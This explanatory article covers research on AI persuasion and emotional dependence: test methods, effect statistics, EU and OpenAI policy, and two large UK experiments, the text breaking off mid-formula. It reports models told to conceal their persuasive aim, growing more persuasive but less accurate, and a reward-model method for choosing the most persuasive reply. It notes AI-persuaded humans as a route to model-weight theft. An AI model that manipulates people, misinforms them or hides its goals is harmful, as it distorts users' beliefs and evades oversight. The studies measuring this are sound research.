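# Measuring how far frontier AI models persuade people and foster emotional dependence

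## What persuasion and dependence tests measure

Persuasion and dependence tests estimate how talking with an AI model changes people's beliefs, their behavior and their attachment to the model. Nearly all of the models are large language models, programs that learn to write text from vast quantities of it. The public mostly knows them as chatbots such as ChatGPT. Evaluators care most about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, list education and health communication among the good uses of a persuasive model, and fraud and misinformation among the bad ones.

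University researchers, AI developers and a few governments do the testing. The British government's testing body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), was founded in 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists randomised trials of emotional dependence among its methods, alongside tests of hacking and biology. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about AISI's experiments on nearly 100,000 people, Gausen (2025) gave two reasons for the work. The first is that reports already link AI influence to suicides, fraud and conspiracy beliefs, but little is known about cause and effect. The second is that an AI system that can persuade a person to act for it could use that person to bring about other dangers, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

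### Persuasion, manipulation, information and dependence

Persuasion is an intentional attempt to change someone's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour through communication. In an experiment, the intention usually comes from the researcher, who instructs the model to argue for a position. The person being persuaded then rates how far they agree with that position, so the natural outcome measure is a shift in opinion.

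Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses. Dementaviciute and colleagues contrast it with rational persuasion, which openly engages people's reasoning with arguments and evidence. A rating scale cannot distinguish the two, because a ten-point shift could come from true statistics or invented ones. A test of manipulation therefore also needs to measure the accuracy of the model's claims, the tactics it used, or whether the person ended up believing something false.

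Even "deception" has different definitions. Gausen uses the word only for deliberate and strategic misinforming. The glossary of the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) defines it as any model behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. A chatbot that reliably repeats an error from its training data would be deceptive under the EU definition but not under Gausen's.

Political information-seeking means using a chatbot to learn about parties, policies or elections when nobody has told the chatbot to persuade. A shift in opinion is hard to interpret in this setting, because a voter who learns what a party actually proposes may have good reason to change sides. Researchers therefore need to measure knowledge, for instance by asking people to sort true statements from false ones before and after they use the chatbot.

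Emotional dependence is a pattern in which a user needs a chatbot for emotional support, is distressed without it, or lets it displace other people or duties. The corresponding trait in the model, which Gausen calls relationship-seeking, is the capability to produce replies that encourage people to treat the system as a social partner. Dependence takes time to form, so tests need to measure attachment repeatedly over weeks. Gausen reported that in AISI's month-long trial, emotional conversations improved people's mood immediately but brought no lasting psychological or social benefit. A test that stopped after one chat would have recorded only the improvement in mood.

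### How researchers calculate an effect

Take an invented experiment. Two thousand people agree to rate the statement "the country should build more nuclear power stations" from 0 (total disagreement) to 100 (total agreement). A computer assigns each of them at random to one of two groups of 1,000. One group talks to a model that has instructions to argue in favour, and the other, the control group, does not. Afterwards agreement averages 62 in the persuasion group and 52 in the control group. The persuasive effect is the difference between those averages:

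62 − 52 = 10 percentage points.

The effect is the difference between the two groups' final scores, here 62 for the persuaded group and 52 for the control group. If both groups started at 50, the persuaded group rose by 12 points and the control group rose by 2 without hearing the case, perhaps because of something in the news. If both started at 57, the persuaded group rose by 5 and the control group fell by 5. The effect is 10 points either way. A study that reports only the change among people who talked to the model can't show how much of that change the model caused.

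Random assignment justifies subtracting one group's average result from the other's, because it makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and every other trait, measured or not. It matters even more for dependence. If heavy chatbot users are lonelier than other people, the chatbot may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have sought out a chatbot. Only assigning people to different amounts or kinds of use can separate the two explanations.

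A passive control group only answers the questions, while an active control group also does something comparable to the treatment, such as chatting with the same model about an unrelated subject for the same length of time. The measured effect depends on which group is used. If the treatment group averages 62, a passive group 52 and an active group 54, the effect is 10 points compared with the passive group but 8 compared with the active group, because spending time with a chatbot moved people by 2 points. Some studies instead compare the model with an alternative, such as a human persuader or a search engine. A difference of zero then means that the model did as well as the alternative, not that it had no effect.

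Any such estimate carries sampling error, which researchers express as a confidence interval. A 95 per cent interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true effect in 95 out of 100 repetitions of the experiment. Suppose individual answers in the nuclear example have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they spread around their average) of 25 points. With *n* people in each group, the interval is roughly

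10 ± 1.96 × √(25²/*n* + 25²/*n*).

For groups of 1,000, that gives 7.8 to 12.2 points. For groups of 50, it gives 0.2 to 19.8, so the effect could be almost zero or very large. Comparing models is harder. If a second model scored 12 points with another 1,000 people, its 2-point lead would have a margin of error of 2.2 points, so the two models might be equally persuasive. Studies that try to rank models therefore recruit thousands of people.

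A rise in the average from 52 to 62 is 10 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 19 per cent, though readers often mistake it for a 10 per cent increase. Everyone might have moved by 10 points, or a fifth of the group might have moved by 50 while the rest did not move, so it is also a mistake, and a common one, to conclude that one person in ten changed their mind.

### Ability, willingness, propensity and impact

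A persuasion score can measure ability, willingness, propensity or real-world impact, and people often report a measure of one as a measure of another. Ability is how persuasive a model can be. Willingness is whether it complies when someone asks it to persuade. Propensity is how often it tries to persuade without being asked. Real-world impact is the effect on beliefs, votes, money or relationships once millions of people use the model.

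Because models refuse some requests, a persuasion score can mix ability with willingness. If refusals count as zero, a model that shifts people by 10 points when it tries but refuses half the time scores 5, the same as a model that always complies but shifts people by only 5 points. Dementaviciute and colleagues found no standard way of handling refusals. Of the seven academic studies whose methods they adapted, five did not mention refusals, one counted them as failed outputs and one treated them as a separate safety result. It is defensible either to count refusals as zero, which measures the model as its developer released it, or to exclude them, which measures what it can do for someone who has bypassed its safeguards.

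To measure ability alone, an evaluator can ask the developer for a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. OpenAI tests such versions for dangerous capabilities under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release.

Propensity is the least settled of the four. Dementaviciute and colleagues describe an earlier study by Zaman and colleagues that measured how often six models manipulated in each of six test environments. A model's rank in one environment barely predicted its rank in another. The average correlation was 0.055, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Zaman and colleagues concluded that models have no stable propensity to manipulate. Six models is a small sample for such a broad conclusion, but the result is reason enough to distrust any single figure for how manipulative a model is.

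Gausen stresses that a model's influence varies with the user and the setting in which a company deploys it, and accumulates over repeated exposure. Participants in an experiment have usually agreed to sit through a conversation on a topic somebody else chose, whereas a voter at home can end the chat at any time. A large effect in the laboratory is therefore evidence that a model can persuade people, but forecasting its effect on an election requires further assumptions about who would talk to the model, for how long, and whether the change in their views would last until polling day.

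### Four kinds of evidence

Gausen considers randomised experiments on people the gold standard because only they measure a change in a person and identify its cause. These experiments are also slow and expensive, and researchers cannot ethically test the worst cases by actually trying to defraud participants or talk them into hurting themselves.

Evaluators often replace the person with a simulated persuadee, usually a second language model playing a part. The tested model argues its case, and the simulated persuadee either reports its opinion before and after or takes some action. In one OpenAI game, for example, a model posing as a con artist tries to extract a donation. These tests are cheap enough to repeat for every new release and can include schemes too dangerous to try on the public. However, a simulated persuadee may not react as a person would. According to Dementaviciute and colleagues,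 researchers have checked only some automated methods against human data. Agreement was strong for methods that score the quality of an argument, but mixed for methods that measure changes in belief or behaviour, which is what simulated persuadees are used for.

Questionnaires can reach a whole population, so they are the obvious way to find out how common a habit is, such as turning to a chatbot for comfort. Many experiments also use them to measure outcomes, asking people to rate their own loneliness or their distress at losing access to the chatbot. Used alone, questionnaires show associations rather than causes, and the answers depend on what people remember and are willing to admit.

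Usage data, meaning the logs of real conversations, avoid that filter. They record what people typed when no experimenter was involved, and can cover months. But the logs have no control group and don't show what happens outside the chat. The developer also normally holds them, so outsiders depend on what the company chooses to analyse and publish.

Gausen orders the methods from simple to demanding: benchmarks that only check whether a model refuses to influence people, simulated conversations, attacks by human experts, usage logs, and randomised trials. The first two are the most common, in large part because they cost less. They are good at detecting persuasive or clingy text, but they don't measure how it affects a reader.

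### What regulators and developers require

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which arise from capabilities at the frontier and could spread widely across the EU market. Companies can choose to comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finalised in July 2025. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code requires signatories to always consider four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, and loss of control over a model.

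The Code defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through the use of persuasion, deception or personalised targeting on large populations or on decision-makers with a great deal at stake. It gives particular weight to long conversations and to influence that people cannot reasonably detect. It puts the capability to manipulate and the tendency to do so on separate lists of risk sources. Emotional dependence is not among the four risks, but the closest item is "public mental health", one of the examples that companies must draw on when they look for additional risks.

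Signatories must run evaluations that hold up outside the test setting, give evaluators access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and in most cases bring in independent outsiders. Each company writes its own risk tiers, so it decides how much manipulation is too much. EPD's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025), from a European democracy-support network, called the wording abstract and asked for named threats such as vote suppression and fabricated election content. The complaint has some force, because a company could satisfy the definition with either a study of opinion shifts or a refusal benchmark, which would measure different things. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a meeting at which a taskforce of signatories was still discussing how to identify realistic manipulation scenarios.

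Enforcement has nevertheless begun. The EU's AI Office gained its powers over these providers on 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). It made its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

By contrast, OpenAI dropped persuasion as a risk category in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025. An early version had tracked it as one of four categories, and by 2025 the company's recent models had reached the "medium" level, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions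 of dollars in damage. OpenAI stated that persuasion risks did not fit these criteria, and that many of them needed society-wide solutions, such as laws on labelling the origin of AI content. It would handle the rest through rules for model behaviour, a restriction on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Persuasion is also absent from the framework's second list, of capabilities that merit more research before OpenAI tracks them.

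That argument depends mostly on the severity threshold. A swayed election or a million unhealthy attachments might do great damage without causing a countable number of deaths, and a framework built around mass casualties will leave out such harms however well anyone measures them.

European law has since brought the subject back. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet EU and Californian rules, includes harmful manipulation among its systemic risks. It sets out tiers of increasing danger for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, but not for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and believes that monitoring after release may suit these risks better than evaluations before release, though the Code asks signatories to do both. Google DeepMind, by contrast, has set a threshold for manipulation, and Dementaviciute and colleagues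 cite it as a developer that evaluates the capability before deployment.

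## The 2025 UK experiment with 19 models and 707 political issues

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) compares four possible causes of a chatbot's persuasiveness: the size of the model, its post-training (further training, after the model has learned to predict text, that shapes how it answers), the instructions it receives, and what it knows about the person it is talking to. AISI carried out the work with researchers at Oxford, the London School of Economics, Stanford and MIT. The team measured the effects of all four in the same way, so readers can compare them directly.

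### How the experiments worked

The team ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. They recruited adults in the UK through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The headline sample of 76,977 counts responses across all three experiments (29,560, 27,605 and 19,812). Many people joined more than one, so the sample includes 42,357 individuals.

Each participant received a randomly chosen policy, such as cutting the UK's carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing became more expensive. Participants said, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much they supported the policy, whether it was a bad idea and whether it would have good consequences. They explained their view in a few sentences, had a text conversation with a model, and then answered the same three questions again. The first conversations covered ten policies, and the later ones drew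 on 697 more, balanced between left-leaning and right-leaning positions.

Conversations lasted between two and ten turns. People earned their fixed fee after two turns, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The second and third experiments had an active control group that chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o about harmless subjects such as dogs, paper books or working from home.

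The persuading model was instructed to win support for the assigned position, to strengthen the agreement of people who already held it, and not to reveal its goal. Participants knew from the consent form that they might talk to an AI, and the researchers explained the purpose afterwards. Because every model was instructed to persuade, the results measure the models' ability to persuade, not their propensity to do so.

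Each conversation also used one of eight randomly chosen strategies. The basic prompt only told the model to be as persuasive as possible. The information prompt told it to lead with facts, studies and evidence that the person was unlikely to know. "Deep canvassing" meant drawing out the person's views before arguing, and "moral reframing" meant tying the policy to the person's own values. Other prompts told the model to tell stories, cite evidence that other people agreed, or argue like a parliamentary debater. The last prompt, "mega", described all of these strategies and let the model mix them.

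### Larger models and better post-training

The researchers measured a model's scale by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into teaching it to predict text. Their figures work out at six operations for each parameter (one of the adjustable numbers in the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore took

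6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations.

The smallest model took about a hundredth of that, and the largest, xAI's Grok-3, several hundred times as much.

Across all models, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain in persuasion of 1.59 percentage points (95 per cent interval 1.07 to 2.13). That trend mixes the effects of scale and post-training, because large commercial models have usually had more and better post-training. To separate the two, the team gave the same post-training, on 100,000 ordinary conversations, to a set of open models, whose parameters anyone can download. Among these, the gain was 1.83 points per tenfold increase (1.42 to 2.25), which suggests that scale matters even when post-training is the same.

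A straight line may overstate how persuasive the largest models are, though. Among the open models in the first experiment, the one with half a billion parameters moved people by 1.24 points, the one with 32 billion by 7.35 and the one with 405 billion by 8.70. A rough calculation from these results suggests that each tenfold increase in compute added about 3 points between the first and second models, and 0.8 between the second and third. A flexible curve fitted the open models slightly better than a line did, but not by enough for the researchers to prefer it.

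An earlier experiment suggests why the gains might come mostly among smaller models. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 models write 720 short messages on ten American political issues and showed them to some of a sample of 25,982 US adults. Readers did not converse with the models. A model of average size moved readers by 5.77 points, with about 2.9 points more for each tenfold increase in parameters. But the two leading commercial models of the time, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters.

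Hackenburg and colleagues then scored each message on whether it was coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Models that averaged 2 or less out of 3 did not persuade people. When the researchers adjusted for this "task completion" score, the advantage of larger models shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant. Message length, reading difficulty, and moral and emotional language did not reliably predict persuasiveness. These results suggest that very small models fail to persuade because they ramble or argue the wrong side, and that extra size adds little once a model can complete the task. The best models already had perfect scores, so the researchers expected the persuasiveness of single messages to approach a ceiling. They had not planned the task completion analysis in advance, and the adjustment can't prove that task completion caused the difference.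 But this explanation fits the British data, where the smallest models had almost no effect.

The 2025 study found no reliable trend with scale among models post-trained by their own developers. The estimate was 0.32 points per tenfold increase in scale, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85, which is too wide to rule out a useful gain. However, a direct test found a weaker trend among these models than among the uniformly trained ones.

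Persuasiveness seems to depend on more than training compute. OpenAI released one version of GPT-4o in August 2024 and another in March 2025, and the researchers believe that both took the same amount of training compute. The older version moved people by 8.62 points and the newer one by 11.76. The newer version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 (10.51) and Grok-3 (9.05), which by the researchers' estimates took about five and twelve times as much compute.

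The trend across all models predicts a gain of 3.19 points from a hundredfold increase in compute. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* describes the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o as larger than that. This is true of the 3.50-point gap across all conditions of the third experiment, some of which added a persuasion technique to the models. For the models as OpenAI released them, the gap was 3.15 points, about equal to the predicted gain. In both cases, seven months of changes to GPT-4o made about as much difference as the trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in compute.

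Post-training is the most likely cause, but outsiders have to infer this. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-4o, and the compute figure is an estimate by the research group Epoch AI. Outsiders also don't know which change made the difference. For evaluators, this means a persuasion score applies to a particular version of a model, and an update under the same name can make the score obsolete.

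### Choosing the most persuasive of a dozen replies

The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. Their most successful method used a reward model, a second model that predicts how persuasive a reply will be. The method had four steps.

1. The team took 56,283 conversations from the first experiment, for which they knew each person's opinion before and after. They cut each one into fragments: the first turn, the first two turns, the first three, and so on.
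2. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to read a fragment and predict how persuasive the whole conversation would turn out to be. To keep it from merely memorising the examples, they also had it predict the person's next message and how the person would rate the conversation.
3. In a new conversation, each time the participant wrote something, the persuading model drafted 12 possible replies (20 in the third experiment).
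4. The reward model scored all the drafts, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score. The same thing happened at the next turn.

Suppose a participant worries that the zero-emissions policy will raise heating bills. One draft sympathises, another describes a family that insulated its house, and a third gives figures for the savings. If the reward model predicts that the third will cause the largest shift, the participant sees only that one. The gain comes from discarding the weaker replies, not from changing the persuading model.

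With Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, this raised the persuasive effect from 5.93 to 8.97 points, a relative increase of 51 per cent, which the paper's abstract gives as the benefit of post-training. This made the small model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which scored 8.55 in the same experiment. The effect for the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama rose from 7.64 to 9.76.

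The team also trained the two Llama models to imitate 9,270 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. The average gain was 0.26 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs*, Hackenburg concluded that fine-tuning can make very small, widely available models as persuasive as huge proprietary ones. That could worry anyone who hopes to limit AI persuasion by regulating a few large companies. But the small model relied on a proprietary one to reach that level. Training it to imitate good conversations barely helped, and the reward model that chose its replies was a version of GPT-4o, which the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service on tens of thousands of paid conversations. A propagandist with a laptop would need substitutes for both GPT-4o and those conversations.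 An open model might replace GPT-4o, but the researchers did not test one.

The method did much less for commercial models. It added 0.63 points on average and had no measurable effect in the second experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so the reward model has less to choose between. They also note that all the drafts in a conversation followed the same strategy. The reward model might do better if it could choose between drafts with different strategies, such as one that tells a story and one that cites a statistic.

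### Personal data and rhetorical strategy

Much of the public worry about AI persuasion concerns microtargeting, in which a campaign tailors its message to what it knows about each voter. The study tested this in several ways. In the first experiment, half of the persuading conversations used a model that had seen the participant's initial rating and written explanation. In the later experiments, the researchers also gave the models participants' age, gender, education, ideology, party and other details, and used such data to train both the persuading models and the reward model.

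On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of about 8.5, and no version of it added as much as 1 point. This gain is small compared with others in the study, but the sample was large enough to show that it is real, and it might still matter to a campaign that reached millions of people. Models without personal information could still read and respond to what participants typed, so the 0.43 points measure only the benefit of knowing about someone in advance. A model that ignored what participants typed might be much less persuasive.

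The choice of strategy made more difference. The models moved people by 8.34 points under the basic prompt and by 10.60 under the information prompt, which is 27 per cent more. The "mega" mixture and the debating style each added slightly more than 1 point to the basic prompt's effect. Storytelling and appeals to what other people think added nothing. Moral reframing lowered the effect by 0.78 points and deep canvassing by 1.53.

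These results do not show that listening and storytelling are poor ways to persuade. Human canvassers have used them with some success, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that people may find empathy less convincing when it comes from a machine. Deep canvassing also spends its opening turns on questions, which leaves few turns for persuasion in a conversation of about seven. The information prompt's advantage is not settled for AI models in general, since a later study reached a contrary finding.

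### Claim density and accuracy

The researchers attribute these results to claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes per conversation. They had GPT-4o extract every such claim from more than 91,000 conversations (466,769 claims in all) and had another version of GPT-4o, with web search, rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. Two professional fact-checkers did the same for 198 messages. Their results correlated with the models' results at 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy.

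Strategies that produced more claims also tended to persuade better. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points (0.23 to 0.38). The reward model increased the number of claims in the Llama models' conversations, although it had not been instructed to look for facts. Claim density accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness across all the experimental conditions, and 75 per cent among commercial models. The strategies that changed participants' opinions most were also the ones from which they reported learning a lot.

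The third experiment used only commercial models. Its results show how strong the pattern is and include an exception to it. The figures below cover conversations with and without the reward model.

| Model | Effect with other prompts (points) | Effect with information prompt (points) | Claims per conversation with information prompt | Claims rated accurate with information prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
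| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 8.5 | 10.4 | 10.9 | 84% |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 11.8 | 15.4 | 27.8 | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 | 15.5 | 22.3 | 72% |
| Grok-3 | 9.0 | 11.8 | 35.3 | 45% |

Every model made more claims and was more persuasive under the information prompt. But Grok-3 made the most claims and was much less persuasive than GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o. The figure of 0.30 points per claim is also sometimes too high. In this experiment, conversations had about 4 claims under the basic prompt and about 22 under the information prompt, which implies a difference of roughly 5 points, but the actual difference was 2.8. More claims evidently help up to a point, but other things matter too, perhaps including how relevant or believable the claims are.

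The experiment can't fully separate the two, because the researchers randomised the prompts but not the number of claims. A model told to cite studies also writes in a more authoritative tone and organises its case differently, and either change could make it more persuasive. If persuasion depends on the number of facts, a model that can produce twenty in nine minutes should be more persuasive than even skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) later tested this.

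Overall, 81 per cent of claims scored above 50 for accuracy, but the changes that made models more persuasive generally made them less accurate. With the information prompt, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent for the newer GPT-4o and from 82 to 72 per cent for GPT-4.5. The newer GPT-4o was also less accurate overall than its predecessor, by more than 12 percentage points. The reward model reduced the Llama models' accuracy by about 2 points. Imitation training, which had not made them more persuasive, increased their accuracy by about 5 points.

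To find out how persuasive the models could be, the team combined every technique. They trained a statistical model to predict which combinations of model, prompt, personalisation and post-training would work best, then selected the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. The statistical model was not trained on the results of the conversations it ranked, which guards against selecting conversations that did well by chance. The persuasive effect in the selected conversations was 15.9 points, against 9.4 for the average conversation, and 26.1 points among people who had disagreed with the policy at the start.

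Conversations with the most persuasive configuration contained 22.5 claims on average, of which 30 per cent were inaccurate. Across all conversations, the average was 5.6 claims, of which 16 per cent were inaccurate. That amounts to nearly seven false or doubtful claims per conversation with the most persuasive configuration, compared with about one in the average conversation.

The evidence suggests that the falsehoods did not make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told the large Llama model to use made-up information, it was no more persuasive than under the standard information prompt, and if anything slightly less. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with a higher share of inaccurate claims were not more persuasive. AISI offers a simpler explanation for the falsehoods, which is that a model that has to keep producing facts eventually runs out of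 reliable ones and uses weaker material.

However, the instruction to make up information raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test could hardly have revealed a large benefit from lying. All 198 messages in the fact-checkers' sample came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, the most accurate of the four models in the table, so nobody has checked the automatic ratings against human judgement for the models that made the most errors.

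It may matter little to users whether the errors make a model more persuasive or only accompany its persuasiveness. A company could end up with a model that misinforms people by training it to be persuasive, without ever instructing it to lie.

### Conversations, single messages and the month after

Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. The message from GPT-4o moved them by 6.1 points and the one from GPT-4.5 by 6.9. Conversations with the same models moved participants substantially more, by an additional 2.9 and 3.6 points, but the single message still had more than half the effect of a conversation.

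The team contacted participants in the first experiment again a month after their conversations, which had lasted a few minutes. For GPT-4o, 36 per cent of the immediate effect remained for conversations on the original ten policies (3.2 of 8.8 points) and 42 per cent for those on the wider set (3.8 of 9.0). This persistence counts against the idea that people were only giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since the influence of a wish to please them should fade quickly.

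The effect of the single message lasted better, falling from 6.05 points to 3.00 after a month, while that of the conversation fell from 8.80 to 3.17. The conversation's lead therefore shrank from 2.75 points to 0.17. The later estimates are imprecise, with an interval of 1.5 to 4.5 for the message, so the conversation could still have had a lead of a point or two. Still, a campaign that cares about opinions on polling day has less reason to prefer chatbots to leaflets than the immediate results suggest. The follow-up covered only the older GPT-4o, and nobody has measured how much of the 15.9-point effect would last.

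### Who took part, and what the numbers leave out

Prolific's members are not a cross-section of the British public. Reweighting the results on model scale to match the census by age, sex and education barely changed them. But reweighting can't correct for traits the census doesn't record, such as whatever makes a person sign up for paid surveys. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which experiments on such volunteers and on representative samples gave strongly correlated results. They argue that the ranking of techniques should hold up better than the exact effect sizes. This seems right, so the finding that post-training matters more than personal data is safer than the estimate that chatbots shift opinion by 9 points.

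All the participants lived in the UK, and the choice of issues favoured opinions that could change. The first ten policies had moderate public support at the start, which left room for opinion to move in either direction. For the larger set, the team screened out topics about individual people, so the study provides little evidence about whether a chatbot could change someone's view of a party leader. Persuasion also varies a good deal by issue. In the American single-message study, Hackenburg and colleagues found much larger effects on veterans' healthcare than on affirmative action.

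The models are also old. GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and Grok-3 were among the most advanced available in May 2025, and developers have since released several generations of successors with different post-training. Because seven months of updates changed GPT-4o's score so much, the scores of these models are a poor guide to those of their successors.

The strongest effects came from long, fact-filled conversations, and AISI considers it unclear how many people would choose to have one outside a survey. But participants continued for an average of five turns after earning their fee, which suggests that some were interested.

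## The 2026 contests between AI and expert human persuaders

A persuasive effect of 10 points is hard to judge without a human baseline, the score that people achieve on the same task. If a good campaigner would have moved the same people by 15 points, a chatbot that manages 10 is a cheap substitute for staff a party could already hire. If the best campaigners manage only 5, the chatbot is more persuasive than anyone the party could hire.

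*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI, argues that readers cannot fully interpret a claim about a model's capability without a suitable human comparison. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, favours comparison with experts, partly because their performance is a more stable reference than the latest models' scores. It also requires authors to report the number of experts and their expertise, because small samples give noisy baselines and "expert" is a loose term.

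Most earlier persuasion research compared AI with weaker opponents, such as random online workers. An exception was *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), which entered the open model Llama 3.1 405B in 100 formal debates against 20 experienced human debaters. The model won 51.2 per cent of them. But independent raters chose the winners, and impressing a judge is a different skill from changing the mind of the person you are talking to.

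In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested the second skill against the strongest human persuaders they could recruit. Several of the researchers had worked on the 2025 UK experiment. Between October 2025 and May 2026, the team ran three studies of political opinions and one of charitable donations. They released the paper in June and a revised version in November.

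### How the team built a strong human baseline

The three studies of opinions had the same basic design. A persuadee (the person whose mind the other party tries to change) rated one of ten British policy positions, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age, on a scale from 0 to 100. A website then paired the persuadee at random with an AI model or with a human persuader who was online. The two exchanged typed messages for up to ten turns, typically over 14 minutes, and the persuadee rated the position again. Nobody told persuadees whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about something non-political.

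The AI side included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20. All the models had instructions to lead with information, the strategy that had worked best in the 2025 experiment.

The first human group was 132 ordinary Prolific users, included for comparison with earlier research. To find better persuaders, the researchers held a four-round knockout tournament over three weeks, in which 1,154 people tried to persuade a separate pool of participants across 9,475 conversations. The researchers invited roughly the top tenth of the persuaders to face the AI, and 87 took part.

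The researchers also recruited 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions and 11 were continental champions. The debaters voted on which policy positions they could argue most persuasively, and all the other persuaders, human and AI, had to argue the same ones. The debaters had three weeks' notice, about eight hours of paid research time and about five practice conversations.

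For the third study, the team hired 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. They had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, and they received the issues a week ahead.

The four best persuaders in each selected or expert group won prizes of £250 to £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for every conversation, based on how their effect compared with the AI's. The debaters earned about £159 each from these bonuses, on top of their hourly pay.

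In the second study, 43 of the debaters returned for coaching. Over two four-hour sessions, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also review their earlier conversations, see how far each one had moved the persuadee, and see what the AI would have written instead at any point.

### AI's lead over each group

Every group of humans moved people's opinions, and AI moved them further.

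| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points, with 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | £24 | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | £30 | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

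AI's measured advantage depends heavily on which humans it is compared with. AI was almost three times as persuasive as random laypeople, but only about one and a half times as persuasive as elite debaters. Most of the gap between laypeople and debaters came from selection. The tournament winners beat the random sample by 2.5 points, and the debaters, who averaged nine years in competition, added only about 1 point more. The canvassers did no better than the tournament winners, but they were professional fundraisers and had to argue policies they hadn't chosen.

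Coaching helped the debaters less than the table suggests. The AI's 4.6-point lead over them comes from an analysis that combined the AI results of all three studies. Compared with the AI in the same study, the debaters trailed by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points after. But their own effect rose by only 1.0 point (interval −0.5 to 2.5), which is not statistically distinguishable from no improvement. The rest of the gap closed because the AI scored slightly lower in the second study.

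Group averages could hide a few exceptional persuaders, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated a score for each person in the first two studies, with separate scores for the debaters before and after coaching. The highest of the 318 scores was 9.9 points, below the AI average of 13.9. The researchers adjusted each score towards the average for that person's group, because most people held too few conversations to give a reliable score of their own. Without that adjustment, three scores were significantly above AI's, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance if every human had been exactly as persuasive as AI.

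AI led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was 8.7 points among people initially fairly opposed to the position and 3.7 among those initially fairly favourable, who had less room to move. In the first two studies, persuadees' dropout rates differed between groups, but AI remained ahead after a correction that used worst-case assumptions about who had left.

### Slowing the AI down

Debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to arrive, while the AI's averaged 294 words and took less than a second. To find out how much these differences mattered, the researchers added to the second study a version of the AI that had to write short messages and wait about 92 seconds before sending each one.

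The delay was easy to impose, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely. The researchers therefore reset each model's word target every day. If *p* is the share of the planned conversations already collected and *m* is the model's average message length so far, the target for the remaining conversations is

(51 − *p* × *m*) / (1 − *p*).

Suppose a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40 per cent of its conversations. Its new target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words, which would bring the final average back to 51.

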